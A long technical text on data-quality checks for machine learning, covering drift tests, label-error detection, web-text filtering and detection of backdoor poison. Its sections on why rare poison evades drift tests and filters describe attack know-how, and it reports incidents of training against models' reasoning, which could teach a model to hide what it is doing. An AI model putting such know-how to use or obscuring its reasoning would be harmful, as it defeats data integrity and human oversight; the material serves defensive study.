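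Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many of these methods in *Failing Loudly*, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They altered some of the test images, for instance by adding noise, rotating them or removing examples of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level.

The most successful method fed old and new images to an ordinary image classifier and ran a KS test on each class probability it produced. Across all the alterations, this method detected 47% of shifts from 100 new images and 79% from 10,000. The classifier trained to tell old images from new detected 21% and 67%, respectively. To the researchers' surprise, testing each dimension separately did about as well as testing them all together with MMD.

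Detection depended heavily on the share of images that were altered. With 100 images, the best single-dimension method detected 64% of shifts when every image was altered, but only 25% when a tenth were. Even with 10,000 images, it missed a third of the shifts that affected a tenth of the data. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that looking for individual outliers might work better in such cases, and say that their approach is not a defence against worst-case attacks.

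### Testing 20,000 features every day

P-values, like z-scores, produce many false alarms when a team tests many features. A team that tests 20,000 features every day at the 5% level should expect 20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000 false alarms a day when nothing has changed. Correlation between the features doesn't change this average, but it makes the count vary more from day to day.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With one test for each of 20,000 features, a test would raise an alarm only if its p-value were below 0.05 / 20,000, or 0.0000025. The chance of any false alarm on a day when the data hasn't changed is then at most 5%, so false alarms would occur on no more than about 18 days a year on average.

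With the corrected significance level, real changes have to be larger to trigger an alert. The multiplier in the KS test is √(ln(2/α) / 2), where α is the significance level, and the correction raises it from 1.358 to 2.607. With 1,000 records in each sample, the threshold for D rises from 0.061 to 0.117. The team needs 3.7 times as many records to detect the same shift as before the correction.

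The loss of statistical power from a Bonferroni correction may be acceptable for a partition with millions of rows, but it is much harder to accept for a small one. The correction is also stricter than necessary when features are correlated, because it counts 40 versions of one measurement as 40 separate tests.

Correcting for multiple tests does not prevent alarms about changes that are real but tiny. With a million records in each sample, the corrected threshold for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is 0.0037, so an ordinary difference between Tuesday and Saturday could set off thousands of alarms. These alarms would be statistically correct, because the distributions did change. A team can reduce them by also requiring a minimum size of change, such as a population stability index (PSI) of at least 0.1, before the system alerts anyone.

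### The July 2026 false-alarm study

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured how often five drift detectors raised alarms over 30 simulated days. The data came from Adult Income, a public table of 14 features for about 30,000 people. For the false-alarm test, each day's batch was a random sample from the same table, so every alarm was false. Singh tried batches of 50 to 500 records and repeated each run with five random seeds.

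A separate experiment gradually raised everyone's age by up to 20 years over ten days. The five detectors were PSI with an alarm threshold of 0.2, the KS test, MMD, a classifier test and least-squares density difference (LSDD), which estimates how far apart two probability densities are.

| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | False-alarm days out of 30, batches of 200 | Share of drift days detected, 20-year shift |
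|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 1.6 | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0% |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 0.4 | 46% |

PSI still raised false alarms on 29 days with batches of 100 and on 12.2 days with batches of 150, which roughly fits the earlier calculation. A stable feature with ten bins has an average PSI of about 0.18 in a batch of 50, so random variation will often push at least one of 14 features past 0.2. In a batch of 200, the average is only 0.045.

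The study's conclusion about Bonferroni is less convincing. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms but also reduced sensitivity. But in the appendix, the corrected and uncorrected false-alarm counts for KS, MMD and LSDD are identical at every batch size from 50 to 500. The detection results don't include the corrected tests, so they can't show whether sensitivity fell. The appendix also gives 0.05 divided by 14 as about 0.007, when it is about 0.0036.

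The uncorrected KS counts are oddly low too. At the 5% level, a single test should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days out of 30, and at least one of 14 independent tests should do so on about 15, but KS averaged no more than 0.4. Perhaps the software applied a correction by default, or an alarm required several features to change, but the paper does not explain its rule for raising an alarm.

MMD probably failed to detect a 20-year change in age because of the settings more than the method. Adult Income includes a column of census weights that run into the hundreds of thousands, and the appendix mentions no rescaling. If the columns kept their original units, differences in those weights would have masked any difference in age.

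This study found that PSI with a fixed threshold is unreliable in small batches. Even companies with a lot of data can have small batches, because a team that splits a partition by customer or by hour may end up with 50 records in a group. The study covers one table, and its simulated days included no weekends or holidays, which would probably have caused more alarms.

Comparisons like this also depend on what counts as a false alarm. Suppose a detector raises one alarm by mistake, then detects a unit change on Monday and raises an alarm every day through Friday. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) excludes the four later alarms as repeats, which gives one false alarm out of two. Counting them as mistakes would give five out of six. Both figures are the share of alarms that are false, which is one minus precision, not the false-positive rate.

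### Why rare poison escapes

Suppose an attacker replaces a fraction e of the records in a partition. Let F_old(x) be the share of ordinary records with a value of x or less, and G(x) the same share among the replacements. Then:

F_new(x) = (1 − e) × F_old(x) + e × G(x)

F_new(x) − F_old(x) = e × (G(x) − F_old(x))

Both G and F_old lie between 0 and 1, so the difference between them can't exceed 1. The replacements can therefore change the KS distance by at most e, whatever values the attacker chooses. The change reaches that limit only if the replacements are as extreme as possible, for example if every poisoned ride is longer than every ordinary one. If the attacker copies plausible distances from real rides, the change is close to zero.

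With a million records in each sample, the 5% threshold is 1.358 × √(2 / 1,000,000), or about 0.0019. An attacker could replace 1,000 records in the new partition, a fraction of 0.001, without producing a shift that large. The poison might occasionally push a batch over the threshold if random variation had already brought it close, but clean batches also sometimes cross it by chance.

Setting the threshold equal to e shows how much data the test would need even against the most extreme replacements:

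n = 2 × 1.358² / e² ≈ 3.7 / e²

| Fraction replaced | Records needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 370 |
| 1 in 100 | 37,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.7 trillion |

If the poison is ten times rarer, the test needs a hundred times as much data to detect it. Collecting more data helps if the poisoned fraction stays the same, but it makes the poison harder to detect if the attacker adds a fixed number of records. For example, 250 replaced records fall below the threshold in any partition of more than about 17,000 records, and poisoning attacks on language models can be that small.

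The same dilution weakens the other tests. If poison replaces a fraction e of the batch, MMD² is e² times what it would be if the whole batch were poison. A classifier that tells old records from new can be right at most 50% + e/2 of the time, or 50.05% if one record in 1,000 is poisoned. A few enormous values can noticeably increase the Wasserstein distance, but an attacker who stays within the usual range of 0 to 4 miles can change it by at most 4e miles.

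The population stability index (PSI) reacts strongly if the poison introduces a category that the old data lack. A rule listing the allowed values would catch this more simply, and an attacker can avoid both checks by using existing categories.

Splitting the data can increase the share of poisoned records in a subset. If all 250 poisoned records come from an account that supplied 1,000 records, they make up a quarter of that account's data, and a test on that account alone might detect them. But testing 10,000 accounts requires a stricter significance level for each test, and an attacker with many accounts can spread the poisoned records among them.

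### Drift that does not hurt the model

A drift test may correctly detect a change that requires no action. Rabanser and colleagues ran drift tests on COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. They trained an image classifier on photographs from one half of the full circle of angles, then gave it photographs from the other half. The tests detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate as before.

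A statistical test detected a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had generally treated as random samples from the same source. The training set's sixes lean slightly further to the right than the test set's. The difference was harmless, even though its p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ was far below the Bonferroni threshold of about 0.00006 for an image with 784 pixels.

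To tell whether a shift is harmful, they suggest labelling the records that the old-versus-new classifier rates most likely to be new, then checking the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this meant labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the records in the sample, so a team with 10,000 rides might need 10 to 100 labels. This is a good method when a team can label only a few records, provided that someone can label them correctly and quickly.

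Researchers distinguish virtual drift, where only the inputs change, from real drift, where the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes. For a model that predicts taxi tips, extra rides from Times Square on New Year's Eve are virtual drift if people tip as they always did. If a payment app starts suggesting larger tips, the model's predictions may become wrong even though the distances and pickup points stay the same. No test on the inputs can detect that, so the team has to wait for labels.

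Detectors that monitor a model's errors can also raise false alarms or miss real drift. *What Changed?* (2026) compared several that track whether each prediction is right or wrong, after trying to tune each one to raise no false alarms on unchanged data. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley stopped raising them only at a threshold where it missed every drift in one of the standard simulated streams.

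The detectors that could be tuned still raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, wrongly implying that the model needed retraining. This can happen when more rides come from a neighbourhood where tips were always hard to predict. The error rate rises, even though what the model learned is still correct. The paper proposes a monitor that tracks inputs and errors separately. It made no mistakes in the benchmark, which is encouraging, but the benchmark comes from the same paper and includes only simulated streams with ten random seeds.

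The measurement can change while the population stays the same. In another example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a credit model treats people with more than two credit enquiries in two months as high-risk. A new lender then looks up everyone for marketing, which raises everyone's count by one. A drift test can flag the column but can't show whether the customers became riskier. The team should fix the feature, since retraining would only fit the model to the marketing enquiries.

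### Choosing a threshold by cost

A 5% significance level says nothing about the consequences of a mistake. Blocking a good batch leaves an older model in use and takes up an engineer's time. Admitting a bad batch may produce a broken model. Call these costs C_block and C_admit, and let r be the probability that a batch is bad, given its drift score. If we treat blocking a bad batch as free, blocking is cheaper on average when:

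r × C_admit > (1 − r) × C_block

which is the same as:

r > C_block / (C_block + C_admit)

If blocking a good batch costs $1,000 and admitting a bad one costs $49,000, the team should block any batch with more than a 2% chance of being bad.

Teams rarely know r for a particular score, but they may be able to estimate the true-positive and false-positive rates of a few candidate thresholds from past batches, or from faults they plant deliberately. With b again as the base rate, the expected cost per batch is:

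b × (1 − TPR) × C_admit + (1 − b) × FPR × C_block

The following invented figures assume that 2% of batches are bad and that blocking a good one costs $1,000.

| Alarm threshold | TPR | FPR | Expected cost if a bad batch costs $50,000 | Expected cost if a bad batch costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 20% | $246 | $396 |
| Medium | 85% | 4% | $189 | $639 |
| High | 50% | 0.5% | $505 | $2,005 |

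The medium threshold is cheapest when a bad batch costs $50,000, and the low threshold is cheapest when it costs $200,000. Du Pisanie and colleagues likewise recommend tolerating less change for credit models where the bank could lose more money. They also suggest using several thresholds, so that a moderate change prompts an investigation and only a large one leads to rebuilding the model.

Even at the medium threshold, about 70% of the blocked batches would be good. If engineers respond by ignoring alerts, as they did at Meta, the true-positive rate in practice falls well below the one in the table. A realistic estimate of C_block should therefore include the attention each false alarm takes.

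Estimates based on past faults are less reliable for attacks than for recurring bugs. When poison is rare, a drift test flags poisoned batches only slightly more often than good ones, so lowering the threshold mostly blocks more good batches.

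## Finding mislabelled, duplicated and low-quality records

A partition can pass every test on its totals and still contain mislabelled, duplicated and low-quality records. Finding these requires scoring each record so that people can review the most suspicious ones first.

### Confident learning

One way to find wrong labels is to train a model on the labelled data and look for records where its prediction differs from the label. Treating every disagreement as an error works poorly, because models make mistakes too and tend to be more confident about some classes than others. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) therefore sets a separate threshold for each class. The method works with any model that gives a probability for every class.

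Each prediction has to come from a model that did not train on that record, since a model can memorise a wrong label and then predict it confidently. Northcutt and colleagues split the data into four parts, train on three and predict the fourth, then repeat until every record has a prediction. Suppose this gives the following probabilities for six photographs.

| Photo | Given label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Margin |
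|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| B | cat | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| C | cat | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.70 |
| D | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| E | dog | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| F | dog | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The threshold for a class is the average probability of that class among the records labelled with it:

threshold for cat = (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.65

threshold for dog = (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.70

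A photo counts as a likely cat if its probability of being a cat is at least 0.65, and as a likely dog if its probability of being a dog is at least 0.70. If a record reaches more than one threshold, its likely label is the class with the highest probability. The next step is to count the records for each pair of given and likely labels.

| | Likely cat | Likely dog |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled cat | 2 | 1 |
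| Labelled dog | 0 | 2 |

Photo C is the only photo labelled cat that is probably a dog. Photo F reaches neither threshold, so the method doesn't count it, although taking the more probable class would have made it an error. Three photos are labelled dog but only two of them appear in the table, so the method scales that row up to three. It then estimates that one label in six is wrong.

The method ranks the records for review by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class. Photo C comes first and F second. With an estimate of one error, a reviewer could stop after checking C.

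In a large dataset, the table of counts can also show which classes annotators confuse. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 images of missiles in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, had the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so these errors are due more to overlapping classes than to careless labelling.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds every label error under certain conditions, including that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. That is a reasonable approximation when annotators confuse similar classes, such as leopards and jaguars, but it doesn't account for their making more mistakes on blurred photographs than on sharp ones.

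The method also misses mistakes that are consistent enough for the model to learn. If annotators label every coyote as a dog, all four models will predict "dog" for coyotes, matching the wrong labels. Near-identical photos with the same wrong label cause a similar problem when they fall into different parts of the split, so it makes sense to remove duplicates first. The method can also miss poisoned records, because models trained on three parts may learn the trigger and then predict the attacker's label in the fourth.

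### Label errors in well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten widely used datasets. Five online workers looked at each flagged example, and it counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with the given label. For two very large datasets, workers checked only a sample. The average error rate was at least 3.3%. Six of the ten datasets show how much the results varied:

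| Dataset | Examples flagged | Errors confirmed | Precision | Confirmed errors as a share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (photos) | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (photos) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.35% |

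Even at 20% precision on CIFAR-10, reviewing the flagged images found errors about 36 times as often as reviewing images at random, which would find an error in about one of every 185.

These rates are lower bounds because nobody reviewed the examples the method had not flagged. For ImageNet, the true rate was about twice as high. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators drew a box around every noticeable object in the 50,000 validation images. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% contained nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

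About 6,000 labels are wrong according to the new annotations. Workers in 2021 confirmed 2,916 errors, but 597 of those images showed both the given class and another one, so their labels would presumably count as correct under the new annotations. The remaining 2,319 suggest that the 2021 search found about 39% of the wrong labels and missed the rest.

People also make mistakes when they relabel data. In an earlier project, ReaL, people accepted or rejected classes proposed by models. Judged against the resulting labels, 15.7% of the original labels are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the two sets of annotations and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. A detector's measured precision can therefore depend considerably on which set is treated as correct.

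Sometimes an image alone isn't enough to determine its correct label. One ImageNet photograph is labelled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that a non-expert can hardly distinguish from a sidewinder. Volkov and colleagues corrected the label after a reverse image search led to a wildlife biologist in Utah, so the evidence came from the photo's provenance.

Researchers later collected about 50 human votes for each CIFAR-10 image. Guo reports that the most common vote differs from the official label for 0.8% of images, more than the 0.54% confirmed in 2021. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning identified in CIFAR-10 did not match well with those that people recognised, which is a reason to review the ranked records rather than delete them automatically.

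A recent audit suggests that older test sets outside photography have similar faults. Researchers test document classifiers on RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents gathered in litigation. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that about 10.5% of its labels are wrong and about 35.2% of test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set. If the test set has the same error rate as the whole collection, a model that scores 98.8% must repeat wrong labels on at least 9.3% of the test pages. In the same audit, a classifier that used only the identification codes added during the litigation was 69% accurate.

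### Does correcting the labels matter?

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found that correcting or removing the label errors they had found in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did not change the ranking of models on those datasets. However, larger models repeated the wrong labels more often than smaller ones. If the share of mislabelled test examples in ImageNet rose by 6 percentage points, the smaller ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

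With Volkov and colleagues' annotations, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for models trained on ImageNet and by 5–6% for multimodal language models. Part of this increase comes from more lenient scoring, which counts any of an image's valid labels as correct. The language models may have gained more because they had learned fewer of ImageNet's mistakes.

Correcting training labels can also help. Word sense disambiguation is the task of deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, such as whether "bank" refers to a river or to money. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a model relabelled the training data, changing 21% of the labels. A system trained on the new labels did better on an independent test set that kept its original human labels. If the new labels had only reproduced the relabelling model's biases, the system probably would not have improved on that test set.

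### Loss during training

Another signal is the model's loss on each record during training, which measures how badly the model predicted the label. The loss is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave that label, so it is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 3.0 if p is 0.05.

Over many passes through the training data, a model tends to learn the patterns that many records share before it memorises odd records. The loss on a wrongly labelled record therefore often stays high after the loss on most other records has fallen. A team can log each record's loss after every pass and review the records with the highest average. Logging adds little computation because training already calculates the loss. The average is more useful than the loss after the last pass, since by then a large model may have memorised the wrong labels too.

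Many experiments exaggerate how well such signals work because they plant errors by changing labels at random. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested a score calculated from a trained model on both planted errors and human mistakes. On CIFAR-100, the score's AUC was 0.993 when 20% of labels were randomly wrong and 0.912 for human mistakes. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. People usually confuse classes that look alike, such as maple and oak trees, which are also hard for a model to separate.

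### Hard examples and rare groups

A high loss shows only that the model's prediction differs from the label. In 2021, confident learning flagged a correctly labelled photograph of an aeroplane because it showed the runway from inside the cockpit. It also flagged a close-up of a small part of an old sewing machine.

Guo ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet's validation images to measure how often persistent failure indicates a wrong label, using Volkov and colleagues' annotations as the truth. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. The recall figures below follow from Guo's other numbers.

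| Images selected | Share of all images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those one ResNet-50 got wrong | about 25% | 28% | about 63% |
| Those all 66 classifiers got wrong | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% |

Precision more than doubles when an image is flagged only if every classifier fails on it, but this rule misses about four-fifths of the wrong labels. Guo also ranked images by the average probability that the classifiers gave to the label, which is close to ranking them by loss. In a list of the same length taken from this ranking, 58% of the labels were wrong, so the simpler method worked almost as well.

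Most of the correctly labelled images on the strict list showed several objects, and the classifiers may have named one of the others. Only 11% of the list were correctly labelled photos of a single object for which no classifier predicted a correct class. Rerunning the classifiers didn't help distinguish these photos from mislabelled ones. When Guo gave the classifiers eight new random crops of each image on the list, they predicted the original label only 0.7% of the time.

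Rare groups cause the same difficulty. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 voice recordings are of people with an uncommon accent, and a speech model has a high loss on half of them because it was trained on so few. If a team deletes the 3,000 recordings with the highest loss, it may delete 500 correctly transcribed recordings of that accent. The retrained model then has even fewer examples of the accent, and the remaining 500 may look like errors the next time the team checks the data.

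If the records include group information, comparing the share removed from each group with the share removed overall would show whether any group is losing a disproportionate number of records. In this example, the team removes 50% of the group but 3% of all recordings. Reviewing a random sample of the deleted records helps even without group information.

Language models can help with human review of labels but can't replace it. Volkov and colleagues describe an earlier case study of difficult images for which GPT-4o's labels differed from those of trained annotators. The annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own about half the time. Guo used two vision-language models to check ImageNet-A, a test set of difficult photographs. The models' estimate of the share of wrong labels was 4%, compared with a human annotator's 10%, and the models missed most of the errors the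 annotator found.

### The filtering chain for web text

Text collected from the web to train a language model usually has no labels. Developers instead run it through a series of filters, each fast enough to apply to billions of pages.

**Source lists** block addresses known for spam or adult content. **Language identification** uses a small classifier to estimate the language of each page, and developers of a mainly English model discard pages in other languages. Simple **rules** then remove pages that are too short or contain too many symbols or too much repeated text. One rule counts common words such as "the" and "of", which are frequent in ordinary English but rare in text such as a list of product codes.

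Scanned books need another kind of check. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, uses word frequencies in ordinary text to calculate how probable each document's words are, and removes documents with low probabilities because they are likely to contain many scanning errors. A page full of errors like "tbe" and "wliich" gets a very low probability. The calculation ignores word order, so a page of correctly spelled nonsense would pass.

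**Quality classifiers** learn to separate examples of good text from random web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open language model and its training data, took its good examples from question-and-answer posts and conversations with chatbots. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful explanation, but the explanation may be false.

The number of records each filter removes is a useful measurement. *FLUX* (2026) reports these numbers for a pipeline that processed 425 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Language identification removed 81% of them. Quality rules originally written for the Gopher model removed only 1.4% of the starting tokens, but about 7% of the tokens that reached those rules. The pipeline kept 8.8% of its input before removing duplicates.

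A rule's share of the documents removed can differ greatly from its share of the tokens removed. The minimum-length rule accounted for 71% of the documents that the Gopher rules removed but only 8% of the tokens, because short pages contain little text. A team that logs both numbers for each new crawl is more likely to notice a fault. For example, if language identification suddenly removes 95% of tokens instead of 81%, the text extraction may have started producing garbled characters.

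### Near-duplicate removal

Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same hash, a short code calculated from the text. Changing one word changes the hash, so near-duplicates require a measure of similarity. Developers usually break each document into overlapping phrases of a fixed number of words and calculate:

s = phrases in both documents / distinct phrases in either document

If two articles have 900 distinct phrases each and share 800 of them, s is 800 / 1,000, or 0.8. *The Common Pile v0.1* uses phrases of 20 words and treats two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of them.

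After removing exact copies, Olmo 3's developers had 12.8 billion documents left, which makes about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, too many to compare one by one. MinHash avoids most of these comparisons. It applies a hash function to every phrase in a document and keeps only the smallest result. For a suitably random hash function, two documents have the same smallest result with probability s, where s is the number of distinct phrases they share divided by the number that appear in either.

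One such result says little, so the method repeats this with many hash functions and arranges the results into b bands of r results each. Two documents become a candidate pair if all r results agree in at least one band. A particular band agrees with probability sʳ, so all b bands fail to agree with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, and:

probability of catching the pair = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With r = 5 and b = 20, the method stores 100 results per document.

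| Similarity | Probability of catching the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% |

A larger r makes accidental matches rarer, and a larger b catches more pairs. The computer can sort documents by the contents of each band and compare only those that match in a band. Olmo 3's developers then calculated the exact similarity within each group of candidates and kept the most recently collected document. They searched 32 parts of the data separately, so two near-duplicates in different parts would both remain.

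### What Olmo 3's developers removed

Olmo 3's web data began as 252.6 billion documents.

| Stage | Documents left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Source lists, rules and language identification | 38.8 billion | 84.6% of documents |
| Exact copies | 12.8 billion | 67% of documents |
| Near-duplicates | 9.8 billion | 23% of documents |
| Repeated passages of at least 500 bytes | 9.7 billion | 14% of the text |

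Fewer than 4% of the documents remained. The developers then sorted them into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 levels of quality. In one example, they drop the lowest-scoring 40% of documents and repeat the top 5% seven times so that the model trains on them more often. They add these copies after removing the duplicates that were already in the web data.

The developers chose how much of each topic to include by training many small models on different mixtures. They then compared a one-billion-parameter model trained on the chosen mixture with one trained on the topics in their natural proportions. They measured bits per byte, which is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability. The chosen mixture lowered the average by 0.056, and the largest improvement on any task was 0.209. Results got worse on 13 of 54 tasks, by no more than 0.035.

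This experiment measured the benefit of choosing topics, not of removing bad pages. In other experiments, repeating the best documents worked better than keeping everything above a quality cutoff. Neither result shows how much the model gained from any single filter, such as the repetition rules. To find out, someone would have to train models with and without each filter, which would be expensive.

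### Data accidents that AI developers have disclosed

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes two data faults. Staff found the first after noticing in testing that early versions of Opus 4 would obey harmful system prompts, the top-level instructions that a developer gives a model at the start of an interaction. They had accidentally left out the only finetuning dataset that contained such prompts. Anthropic doesn't think this was the only cause, and fixing the behaviour took several changes to the training.

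No test on individual records could have found this fault, because the records were missing. Comparing the datasets in a training run with a list of expected datasets would have revealed it.

The other fault involved about 150,000 transcripts from an Anthropic experiment on deceptive AI behaviour. Anthropic had published them, and they ended up in Opus 4's training text without the system prompts explaining that the scenario was fictional. Staff noticed that an early version of the model sometimes referred to "Jones Foods", a chicken company invented for the experiment, as if it were involved in the model's own training.

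Anthropic mostly stopped the behaviour by adding training examples of ordinary responses to the same prompts. It also began putting distinctive strings in the transcripts it publishes so that developers can find and exclude them. It could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment for Opus 4, because the model's training data had already described them.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that a reward signal used in training favoured answers that mentioned goblins. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the "Nerdy" personality option produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, making these mentions about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. A feedback loop in training then made goblin mentions more common in the other modes too.

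OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and employees noticed it mentioning goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI instructed Codex to avoid the subject.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the Mythos model's chains of thought (its written reasoning) to the function that scored its answers in training. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing. Logging which fields the scoring function received could have exposed the error even if no one noticed a change in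 the model's behaviour.

Records about the data can also be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the model had trained only on the public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. According to the changelog, the model had also trained on the public test puzzles, and Anthropic replaced the chart's scores on those puzzles with scores on puzzles the model had not trained on.

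In the cases of the omitted dataset, the transcripts and the goblins, people discovered the data fault because a model behaved oddly. These cases may be unrepresentative, since faults that cause no visible oddity are less likely to be discovered and disclosed.

### What these filters do to poison

The filters for web text remove crude poison along with other junk. If someone posts the same page on thousands of sites, removing exact copies leaves only one. Rules on symbols and repetition catch keyword spam, and source lists can block a known bad site.

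A well-written page that contains a false claim or a trigger can pass the length, language and repetition rules. Near-duplicate removal also misses poisoned pages if they share little besides that claim or trigger, because their similarity is close to zero. The transcripts in Opus 4's training data were accidental, but they show that correctly spelled, grammatical text can cause unwanted behaviour.

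A quality classifier could increase the amount of poison in the training data. If 250 poisoned documents scored in the top 5% of their topic, and the pipeline repeated documents in that tier seven times, the model would train on 1,750 copies.

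## Finding poisoned examples by their effect on a model

A poisoned photograph can pass every check on its pixels and label and still have an unusual representation in a model trained on it. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use a street-sign classifier to explain why. An attacker puts a sticky note on some stop signs and labels the photos "speed limit". The trained model then gives the answer "speed limit" both when it identifies the features of a real speed-limit sign and when it identifies those of a stop sign plus the note. The values inside the network can therefore differ even though the outputs match.

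A detector that reads these values can find poisoned photos that confident learning misses.

### Activation clustering

The method that Chen and colleagues propose, activation clustering, has six steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and keep the values from the last hidden layer.
3. Sort these representations by class.
4. Compress each representation to ten numbers, using independent component analysis.
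5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the clusters stop changing.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even when a class is clean. Comparing their sizes is the quickest way to judge them. In Chen and colleagues' tests, clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while classes with 15% poison split 85/15.

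A silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters are separated, was less reliable. The paper suggests a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but a class of warning signs scored 0.09 both when it was clean and when 30% of it was poisoned.

The best results came from leaving out the suspect cluster, training a new model and having that model classify the omitted examples. For poisoned classes of handwritten digits, the new model assigned 90% to 98% of the omitted images to the digit they really showed. Each check requires an extra training run.

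When poison made up 10% of each digit class, clustering the model's learned representations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also separated film reviews without error, where the poison consisted of positive reviews with an added signature and the label "negative". A person can see that the labels are wrong by reading a few of the 479 reviews in the suspect cluster, one of which began "Best indie of the year".

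These experiments poisoned a large share of the affected class, between 10% and 33%. If only five of 5,000 examples are poisoned, k-means will probably divide the class by some natural difference, such as the background, because that accounts for more of the variation. Subtle triggers are also a problem. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean images did not separate well on CIFAR-10 when the trigger was a single pixel. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to get around the method, but they did not test it against an attacker who was trying to.

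### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction instead of a cluster. If many poisoned examples share a trigger, their representations should all be shifted the same way from the rest of the class, which increases the variance in that direction. The method again trains a model on the untrusted data and sorts the representations by class. For each class, it then does the following:

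1. Centre the representations by subtracting their mean.
2. Find the direction v in which the centred representations have the greatest variance, using singular value decomposition.
3. Score each example by its squared distance from the mean along that direction: score(x) = ((R(x) − mean) · v)², where R(x) is the representation of x.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, taking 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the team thinks possible.

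Finally, the team retrains the model from scratch on what is left.

For example, suppose that a class has 1,000 examples and each representation is just two numbers, with a variance of 1 in both directions. An attacker's 50 examples, 5% of the class, are shifted by 6 along the first direction. If e is the shifted share, the variance in that direction becomes:

1 + e × (1 − e) × shift² = 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 ≈ 2.7

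The variance in the second direction is still 1, so the first direction clearly stands out. The shift moves the class mean to 0.3, so a typical poisoned example is 5.7 from the mean. Its score is about 32, while clean examples average about 1.1. If the team allows for 50 poisoned examples, it removes the 75 highest-scoring examples, which will almost certainly include all 50 poisoned ones and 25 clean ones.

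Now suppose that only one example, 0.1% of the class, is shifted:

1 + 0.001 × 0.999 × 36 ≈ 1.04

With 1,000 examples, a measured variance differs from its true value by about 0.045 by chance, so the second direction could easily have the larger measured variance. Real representations have many more directions. With 64 directions and no poison, the largest measured variance would be about 1.5, so a variance of 1.04 would not stand out.

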